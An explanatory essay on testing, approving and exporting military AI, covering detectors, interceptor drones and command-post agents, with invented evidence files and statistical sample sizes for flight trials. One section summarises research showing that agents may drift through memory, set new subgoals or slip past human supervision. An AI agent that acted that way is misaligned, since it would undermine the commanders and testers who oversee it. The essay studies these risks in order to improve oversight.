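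The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend). That month, Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. This implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

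The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, calling some of its work redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The services still run their own operational tests, but Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to set standards for realistic tests and to direct further testing when a fielded system changes.

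A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the review process into law and make the same office responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive enemies. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be very useful for systems that move between theatres, because a unit in the Gulf could learn about a fault that a unit in Europe had already found.

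### Britain, NATO and Ukraine

Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to defence AI in general, including decision-support systems that the American directive leaves out. It implements principles the defence ministry adopted in 2022, which require AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The 2022 text also calls for regular review and testing, particularly as systems learn or move into new contexts. This applies directly to a change of theatre, but the text doesn't specify how different a context must be before earlier test results no longer apply.

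NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes a similar principle that states should test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life. Each member state approves its own systems, so NATO cannot prevent a member from fielding a poorly tested detector.

Ukraine's defence ministry approves equipment for military use through codification, which gives each product a stock number. The government has simplified the procedure during the war. The ministry's announcements of newly codified drones typically describe range or payload, but not the recall or precision of any detection software. Codification is better suited to a drone's airframe than to detection software that changes every month. Ukraine depends heavily on soldiers to report or abandon software that has stopped working.

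### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use, with the evidence for each step. Kapusta and colleagues propose building military AI approvals around one top-level claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Developers break this down into smaller claims that they can test. Here is an invented example for a detector that helps analysts watch drone video:

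- Claim: in eastern Ukraine, on clear summer days, the detector finds at least 60 per cent of uncovered armoured vehicles and raises no more than three false alarms an hour.
- Evidence: on 40 flights left out of training, it found 312 of 450 vehicles (69 per cent) and raised 88 false alarms in 50 hours (1.8 an hour).
- Argument: the test flights used the same cameras and software version as the units that will use the detector, in the same region and season, and annotators marked the vehicles without seeing the detector's output.
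- Expiry: the claim lapses at the first snow, after any software update, or if recall falls below 60 per cent in a monthly check.

If the army moves the detector to the Gulf, the evidence is still true, but the argument fails because the evidence comes from a different region. The officer responsible can see which step of the argument no longer holds and which test would support it.

Assurance cases can also reveal dangers that separate teams of specialists miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look for ordinary software weaknesses in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may pass the robot even though an altered image could make it move dangerously, because neither checks for that.

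The method's main weakness is that the people who want the system approved often write the safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because the people involved assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant the aircraft was safe. A drone's combat record could easily encourage the same assumption. Armed forces can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for evidence against each claim.

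### AI agents in command posts

An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, uses tools such as databases and can remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods can support such promises. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agents.

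| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into types and test a sample of each | Two similar-looking orders to move a unit can have very different results |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools or other agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent results from a stable process | An early variation affects every later step |
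| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory can alter its behaviour without an update |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent can set new subgoals or change priorities |
| Parts that work separately also work together | Agents can produce sensible outputs that conflict |
| A person can supervise | The person may lack time or misunderstand what the agent is doing |

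The first assumption is easiest to see in one of the paper's scenarios. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit, and then proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both proposals as "unit reassignments" and checks only one could miss the one that leaves the attackers exposed.

Average accuracy per step is also misleading for long tasks. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only 67 per cent of the time. Real agents sometimes correct an earlier mistake or build on it, so testers have to run complete tasks many times and record the steps taken as well as the result.

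The fifth assumption matters most when an agent moves between theatres. American rules expect developers to retest after changes to the software or the environment, but an agent that remembers three months of work in Europe may act differently from the version that passed the test, even though nobody has updated it. If it then moves to the Pacific, its environment changes too, while it still has its memories of Europe.

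Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot justify broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Testers could then show that an agent works within a bounded mission, that built-in limits block certain actions and that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. Approval would become "a continuing act". The evidence would have an expiry date, and a named owner would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

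This cautious conclusion is probably right about what the public record supports, though classified programmes may have better methods. The paper infers the weaknesses from how agents work and includes no experiments of its own. It also identifies human supervision as a problem but does not assess how to test it, even though supervision is the safeguard that armed forces mention most often.

### Is combat the best test?

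Supporters of testing in combat can argue as follows:

1. A proving ground cannot reproduce a real enemy.
2. Soldiers at the front find faults faster than testers do.
3. Every week of delay costs lives that the system could have saved.
4. Armed forces should therefore field AI early and finish testing it in combat.

The HX-2's record supports the first premise, since the drone did much worse at the front than at Munster. But many faults appear even without an enemy, so the premise is a reason to add front-line trials after proving-ground tests, not to skip those tests.

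The second premise is true of obvious faults, such as a motor that won't start. It is much weaker for accuracy, because combat has no control group. If losses fall after a unit receives new software, the cause may be the software or a lull in the fighting. Supporters can reply that an army can create a comparison group without holding back any systems. New systems usually arrive in small batches, so commanders could draw lots to decide which units get them first and compare those units with the ones still waiting.

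Recording errors is a bigger problem, partly because crews under fire have little time to fill out forms. Automatic logging helps, and the Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. But an attack drone destroys its own log when it hits something, and jamming may prevent it from sending a copy first. A second drone can film the impact, but it may still be impossible to tell who was inside a vehicle.

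The third premise has official backing in the United States. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo that requires reviewers to treat delays in approving defences against drones as operational risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a revised memo in November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This is partly reasonable, because waiting does cause harm that a safety review can easily leave out. The September memo also limits its quicker approval of software and networks to tested and validated systems. But officials who must report every delay, and need not report harm from hasty approvals with the same care, will have a reason to approve too much.

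How much delay costs depends on whether the system works, which is what the test is for. Suppose a new system has an even chance of working. If it works, it saves five lives a week, and if it doesn't, it costs three, for example by misidentifying friendly troops. A four-week test would reveal which is the case. These are the average results over 50 weeks:

| Decision | Net lives saved |
|---|---|
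| Test for four weeks, then field it only if it works | 115 |
| Field it now, withdraw it after four weeks if it fails | 119 |
| Field it now, withdraw it after ten weeks if it fails | 110 |
| Field it now and never notice that it fails | 50 |

With these invented numbers, testing in combat is slightly better than testing first if the army notices a failure within about six and a half weeks, and much worse if it never notices. Urgency can therefore justify skipping earlier tests only if the army keeps good records, which is hardest to do in combat.

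The most serious objection to testing AI in war is harm to bystanders, because civilians near the front have not agreed to take part in a trial. Supporters can answer that civilians also die when defences arrive late, and that the weapons already in use make mistakes too. This argument is strong for an interceptor that chases attack drones over open fields, since it mostly endangers the same people it protects. It is much weaker for software used to find militants in a crowded city, because the errors fall on people other than those being protected. It is also weak for an army at peace, which has time to test and no attacks to stop.

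Armed forces can first run new software at the front without letting it act. A detector can process live video and record what it would have attacked, while crews work as before. Annotators then compare its choices with what the video shows. This gives the army data on a real enemy without putting civilians at risk from the software's mistakes. Such a trial can't show how crews will behave once they rely on the software, or whether a drone will hold its target in the last seconds of an attack, so the army would need to follow it with a small number of supervised missions.

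## What exported systems should have to show

A company that has tested a drone for one army does not have to show a foreign buyer how it performed, and export law does little to change this. When officials decide whether to license an arms sale, they mainly consider who the buyer is and how it might misuse the weapon. The buyer has to find out for itself whether the software can recognise a tank in local terrain, such as desert.

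### What present law covers

| Rules | What officials consider | Evidence that the system works in the buyer's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Risk of war crimes, serious human rights abuses, terrorism and diversion to other users | Not required |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (42 countries that coordinate their control lists) | Which goods and software need a licence; each country then decides for itself | Not required |
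| EU common position on arms exports (2008) | Eight criteria, including human rights, regional stability, diversion and the buyer's technical and economic capacity | Not required |
| US arms export licensing | Foreign policy, national security, the end user and the stated use | Not required |
| Israel's defence export law (2007) | Similar questions, with separate licences for marketing and for export | Not required |
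| Ukraine's reopened exports | State approval; the system was still taking shape in 2026 | No requirement reported |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Nothing, if the system is exclusively for military use | Not required |

Under Wassenaar, technical performance matters only in deciding what to control. The arrangement's list of dual-use goods, for example, covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more. A longer flight time can therefore make a licence necessary, but a detector that confuses lorries with tanks has no effect on whether one is needed.

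The EU common position comes closest to a performance test. It requires officials to consider whether the purchase suits the buyer's technical and economic capacity, and whether the buyer is able to operate the equipment. They might object to selling advanced jets to a country that lacks the mechanics to maintain them. But a detector trained on data from Ukrainian fields can fail on other terrain even when a technically excellent army operates it.

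A government could still demand performance evidence under existing export rules. The Arms Trade Treaty and the EU common position both require officials to consider the risk of serious violations of the law of war, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Officials can hardly judge that risk for a drone that selects its own targets unless they know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Most licensing officials probably think these requirements concern buyers who break the law deliberately or recklessly, and that an honest mistake caused by software is usually not a serious violation. But a buyer that knows the error rate is high and attacks anyway has a much weaker claim to have made an honest mistake, so it matters whether the exporter disclosed the rate.

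The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms and their parts but does not list software. The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties to it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk civilian systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, to use data that take account of the place and setting in which the system is meant to be used. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same vehicle detector to a civilian police force and an army, the Act could apply to the police sale, but the army would have no right to the same information.

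Ukraine banned weapons exports in 2022. When the Gulf states asked for interceptor drones in March 2026, officials had only recently begun to discuss replacing the ban with a state-regulated market (Kullab and Arhirova 2026, Associated Press). By August, according to The Washington Institute, Ukraine had changed its rules to encourage foreign sales and let in more private companies. Neither account mentions any requirement to show how a product performs in the buyer's country. The published criteria under Resolution No. 310 for access to Ukraine's training data concern only the applicant's identity and ties.

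Kyiv has reasons both to export quickly and to test first. President Zelensky proposed swapping interceptors for Patriot missiles, which Ukraine badly needs, so a long test would delay a trade valuable to both sides. But a conspicuous failure in the Gulf could damage Ukrainian sales for years.

### Where the international talks stand

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The member states instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding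 whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The experts can build on a report they adopted on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, though one that did not reflect all the progress made. The report is weaker on exports than an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under that draft, states were to refrain from transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (the law of war).

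The day before the group adopted its report, the chair removed a paragraph that Austria's delegate described as covering "manufacturing and other issues". This was almost certainly the paragraph on transfers, which began with manufacturing. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair removed it because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as implying treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address responsible transfer and the danger of weapons reaching someone other than the intended recipient.

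The deleted paragraph applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully, so it would have helped buyers less than it seems. An army can lawfully use a detector that fails in dust by flying it only on clear days, so an exporter could have sold one without disclosing the flaw.

A more useful requirement survived in the chair's summary, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The summary bases measures to reduce risk on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects "in different circumstances". They probably cannot understand a detector's effects in a new theatre without evidence from there or somewhere similar. Negotiators could turn this requirement into a testing duty but have not yet done so.

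The report's definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that, read literally, this could include sensors and analysis software merely because they might feed data to such a weapon. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of these components under Article 36, though it is unclear whether the experts intended this. A vehicle detector sold separately for use by analysts could count as part of a weapon once the buyer connects it to an attack drone.

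REAIM, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands started in 2023, has a wider scope that includes decision-support systems. Its 2026 conference in Spain drew more than 80 delegations and produced a final report called "Pathways to Action", according to heise's *Artificial Intelligence*. Only about a third of the countries present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not. UN representatives at the conference also gave the go-ahead for a list of voluntary measures for industry. The *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is a voluntary guideline of this kind. A buyer can make such measures binding by writing them into a contract.

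The UN has since added another forum on military AI, described in *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026). None of these processes currently gives a buyer the right to see a test result.

### Who should do the testing?

One answer is for buyers to test the systems themselves. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, 2026), written with Netta Goussac for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recommends that states use procurement to carry out their commitments on responsible AI, and that they publish clear expectations for suppliers. A buyer knows its own roads, weather and likely enemies better than the seller does, and it can refuse to pay. Russia's view in Geneva, that states should choose their own forms of human control, also favours leaving the matter to each country.

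This works for a country like Germany, which has proving grounds and engineers and could limit its first firm orders for attack drones to qualification. A small country under attack may have neither the staff nor the time. Buyers also cannot inspect the training data, so they can measure a failure but not explain it.

An exporter would have to state the conditions of use and retest the system for the new theatre. The duty would fall on exporters because they hold most of the information. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. Armenia has requested rules on responsible transfer, and The Washington Institute has called for responsible technology-transfer rules between Ukraine and the Gulf. Both proposals are compatible with such a duty, but neither includes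 a retesting requirement.

An exporter wants to pass its own test, so it might film the target vehicles at noon on an empty road. The buyer can guard against an easy road by choosing the test site. The exporter might also define the conditions of use so narrowly that every later failure falls outside them. Narrow conditions are still better than none, because the buyer can see how little the exporter has tested.

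Some governments want common rules instead. Austria, which led the push for a binding protocol with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, warned the conference's preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Austria was talking about law, and a shared performance certificate would also need technical standards. Such a certificate could spare a company from repeating similar paperwork for each customer and would help buyers without test staff.

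A detector's accuracy depends on the theatre, so no certificate can guarantee it everywhere. The label "certified" could easily become as uninformative as "combat-proven". An international standard for test methods seems more promising than a single pass mark. It could specify how to count failures, separate training footage from test footage and report false alarms, while each buyer sets the test conditions and the acceptable error rate.

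Companies would have to help write a standard like this because they have much of the expertise. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the danger that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In this case, they might push for tests on footage they supply. Requiring at least one test on footage the seller has never seen would remove much of the advantage this gives them.

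The last position is that some systems should not be sold at all. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) supports the ban on targeting people, partly because developers can reduce but not eliminate bias in a system. Neither proposal is specifically an export rule, but a country that accepts a ban on using these weapons would have little reason to export or import them.

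Supporters of the ban have a good argument that more testing would not settle the matter. Whether a soldier may attack someone can depend on what that person is doing, and a fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. Even a detector that found every rifle would not establish whether the person carrying it was a lawful target. The best reply is that frightened soldiers misjudge people too, and a machine might eventually do better. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can already reduce harm. Developers could collect some evidence by running the software without letting it act, but until they publish good results, a ban on exporting these weapons seems reasonable.

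Stop Killer Robots also argues that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This is a strong objection to approving AI agents by simulation. It is weaker for a vehicle detector, because testers can run it repeatedly on the same recording and count its errors. The main difficulty in testing a detector is getting recordings from the place where it will be used.

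A joint test is probably the best arrangement for vehicle detectors. The exporter provides an evidence file, the buyer provides the roads and vehicles, and staff from both countries watch the flights.

### An evidence file for a Gulf buyer

The product and all test results in the example below are invented, and the example does not describe an existing rule. A Ukrainian company has trained a vehicle detector on footage from eastern Ukraine and offers it to a Gulf state, which wants to use it on reconnaissance drones over its coast and desert border. An analyst will check every detection.

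The file that comes with the detector has six parts:

- Data origin: 60,000 frames from 1,200 flights over eastern Ukraine between March 2024 and June 2026, with the number of flights by month, region and camera, and the share of labels that a second annotator corrected.
- Conditions of use: daylight, clear air, drone height between 200 and 800 metres, two named camera models, and an analyst who has completed a three-day course.
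- Results: recall for each class of vehicle in each kind of weather, with the number of vehicles behind every percentage.
- False alarms: results on local civilian vehicles, listed by type.
- Updates: who may change the model, how quickly and after which tests.
- Incidents: what each side must report and by when.

The company may not be able to write the first part alone. If it trained the model on Avengers Labs, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence would have to supply and sign the description of the data. Without that description, the company could not fully document the origins of the product it was selling.

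Another problem is that the buyer's army may use the same vehicles as the enemy in the training footage. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates both own BMP-3s, Russian-made infantry fighting vehicles that Russia also uses in Ukraine. Annotators working on Ukrainian footage would mostly have marked them as targets. Even if the detector recognised a BMP-3 in the Gulf perfectly, the analyst would need another way to know whose it was. The file should therefore state that the software identifies a vehicle's type but not which side it belongs to. The buyer can, however, use its own BMP-3s to test the detector by filming them in the desert.

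The results might look like this:

| | Eastern Ukraine, clear | Gulf, clear | Gulf, dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks found | 180 of 200 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Infantry fighting vehicles found | 170 of 200 (85%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | Not tested |
| Military lorries found | 140 of 200 (70%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | Not tested |

A buyer who received only the overall figure for Ukraine, 82 per cent, would miss nearly all the important results. Detection transfers fairly well for tanks in clear weather but not for lorries, perhaps because the local ones are a different colour or carry different loads. The result in dust is poor but uncertain, since nine out of 20 is compatible with true recall of anywhere from 26 to 66 per cent. The two untested boxes are worth printing because the buyer can use them to decide which flights to arrange next.

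Civilian vehicles need their own test, because Gulf roads have many types that are rare near the Ukrainian front, such as water tankers. From above, an excavator on a trailer can look much like a self-propelled gun. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector raises a false alarm on fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the testers need to run it on about 3,000 different vehicles without a false alarm. A drone could film that many beside a busy road in a day. But if 2,900 of them are cars and only five are excavators, the testers will learn almost nothing about how the detector handles excavators, so the file should give the number of each type.

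### How many flights are enough?

The buyer also wants to know how the complete system performs, including the drone, camera and analyst. To test this, the buyer first has to define a trial and a failure. Here, a trial is one flight over ten armoured vehicles hidden among ordinary traffic in places the crew doesn't know. The flight fails if the system finds fewer than six of the armoured vehicles or if the analyst passes on more than one false target.

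This standard is stricter than it looks. A system with 70 per cent recall and independent misses would find fewer than six vehicles on about 15 per cent of flights. With 80 per cent recall, this would happen on about 3 per cent of flights.

Suppose the buyer wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of flights fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer needs enough flights that a system with a failure rate of 5 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

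0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The buyer therefore needs 59 flights without a failure. A system with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 5.1 per cent chance of completing 58 flights without a failure, and a 4.8 per cent chance of completing 59. The same formula gives 29 flights for a failure rate under 10 per cent and 299 for one under 1 per cent.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 2 per cent is well within the buyer's limit, but it has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. The buyer can make the test fairer by requiring more flights and allowing a few failures. Passing any of the tests in the following table supports the same claim, that the failure rate is under 5 per cent.

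| Failures allowed | Flights needed | Chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The buyer and seller have to choose a row before the first flight, because if the seller can restart the count after each failure, even a poor system will pass eventually. They also have to agree on how to count a drone that does not take off. For a buyer who needs to watch a border, that is a failure, even though the detector did not cause it.

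Fifty-nine flights over the same parked tanks on one January morning would satisfy the formula but, like near-identical video frames, would provide very little evidence. Testers should move the vehicles between flights, change crews and spread the flights over several weeks.

Even a well-run test covers only the conditions testers tried. If they made all 59 flights over open desert on clear days, they have no results for dust, night or the coast. Spreading the flights across all eight combinations of day or night, clear or dusty, and desert or coast would leave about seven for each, and seven flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 per cent. To support a separate claim of a failure rate no higher than 5 per cent for each combination, testers would need 8 × 59, or 472, flights.

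Few buyers would pay for 59 flights in every condition, and most would not need to. They could make all 59 in the two most common conditions and a dozen in each of the others. In the less-tested conditions, analysts would use the system only as a prompt to look again. The buyer would then widen the conditions approved for full use as it collected more results.

### After the sale

When the company retrains the model, the buyer can keep the recordings of the 59 flights and run the new version on them overnight instead of repeating every flight. The company must not get copies of these recordings for training, or the test would lose its value. For a drone that steers itself, the buyer would also have to fly some of the trials again, because a different decision by the software would have changed what the camera saw next.

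A contract should at least require the company to announce every update in advance and keep the previous version available in case the new one is worse. It should also set a deadline for adding a new type of enemy vehicle once the buyer has supplied pictures. If the company depends on Ukrainian data, the contract needs to cover what happens if Kyiv suspends access or the company closes. One solution is to deposit the model and training software with a third party, who would release them to the buyer in either case.

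The rule for when a modified system must be retested needs careful wording. The GGE on LAWS draft called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" as too permissive, and the chair of the talks later preferred "material" to terms such as "substantially", which he considered ambiguous. A contract can avoid this dispute by setting numerical limits. For example, the buyer might reject any update that lowers recall for any class by more than two percentage points on the buyer's recordings, or that causes even one new false alarm on a bus or ambulance.

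Incident reports would let buyers learn from each other. The same UN draft required states to have internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, but such procedures do not warn other countries that use the same software. Under a better arrangement, the buyer would tell the company about any serious misidentification within a few days, even if an analyst caught it in time, and the company would send its other customers a description without names or places. The Patriot's clock error in 1991 showed that an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time, so the contract could also require the company to respond with a correction or a temporary limit on use.

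Buyers will hesitate to report mistakes that embarrass them. Keeping reports confidential would help, as would a rule that the company must fix a fault for free only if the buyer has reported it.

### Secrecy, speed, cost and sovereignty

Governments and companies will probably object first that test results reveal secrets. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the UN report should require sharing "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to another automatic UN transcript. The evidence file contains none of these. It consists mostly of counts, which a buyer can check without seeing the code.

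The results are more sensitive. An enemy who learned that the detector finds only 45 per cent of tanks in dust would wait for a dust storm, so the detailed tables should stay between the two governments. Ukraine's own army may use a related model, so a leak in the Gulf could also help Russia. The company can reduce this risk by giving the buyer full results for the Gulf and only a summary of those for Ukraine. The public could still learn that a test took place, how many trials it had and who observed it.

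Delay is a more serious objection in a war. Zelensky said that countries in the Middle East had fired more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days in March 2026. The Ukrainian drone maker General Cherry told Kullab and Arhirova that it could be ready to help within days. At six flights a day, 59 flights take ten days and 472 take 11 weeks. No government under bombardment would wait 11 weeks for an interceptor or should have to.

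But testing can continue after an urgent delivery. Crews can record every launch against a real drone as a trial, as long as they include the failures, and a busy air-defence unit may reach 59 launches quickly. A waiver could expire after 90 days unless the buyer has these records by then. Ukrainian manufacturers told Kullab and Arhirova that training crews and connecting interceptors to radar were harder than making the drones, so the buyer may be able to do some testing while it waits for the rest of the system. A buyer at peace has less reason to skip tests of a vehicle detector.

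Testing would cost little compared with the weapons. Ukrainian interceptors cost about $1,000 to $2,000 each, so 59 would cost at most $118,000. Even if each one flew against a real Shahed, which costs about $30,000, the total would be under $1.9 million, while a single Patriot missile costs millions. Testing a detector destroys nothing, so the main expenses are fuel, staff and annotators. A small company might still struggle to repeat the test for every customer. Neighbouring countries with similar terrain could share the results for desert and dust and each add a shorter test on their own roads.

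Some buyers will also see a foreign testing rule as interference. The Washington Institute lists American constraints on end-use monitoring among the reasons Gulf states are looking for other suppliers. If Ukraine insisted on long inspections, a customer could turn to a seller that doesn't require them. This is a good argument against letting the exporter's officials control the test or collect the buyer's military data. It is much less persuasive against disclosure, because the duty falls on the seller and the buyer can ignore what it learns. An exporting country could require the evidence file for every sale and let a buyer decline the local test in writing.

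A government can sign a waiver accepting an untested detector's risks for its own soldiers, but it cannot accept them on behalf of people across the border, whose water tankers the detector may mistake for military lorries. The exporter should therefore refuse any waiver of the false-alarm test for an armed system that will operate near civilians. One day of filming beside a busy road could provide most of what the test requires.
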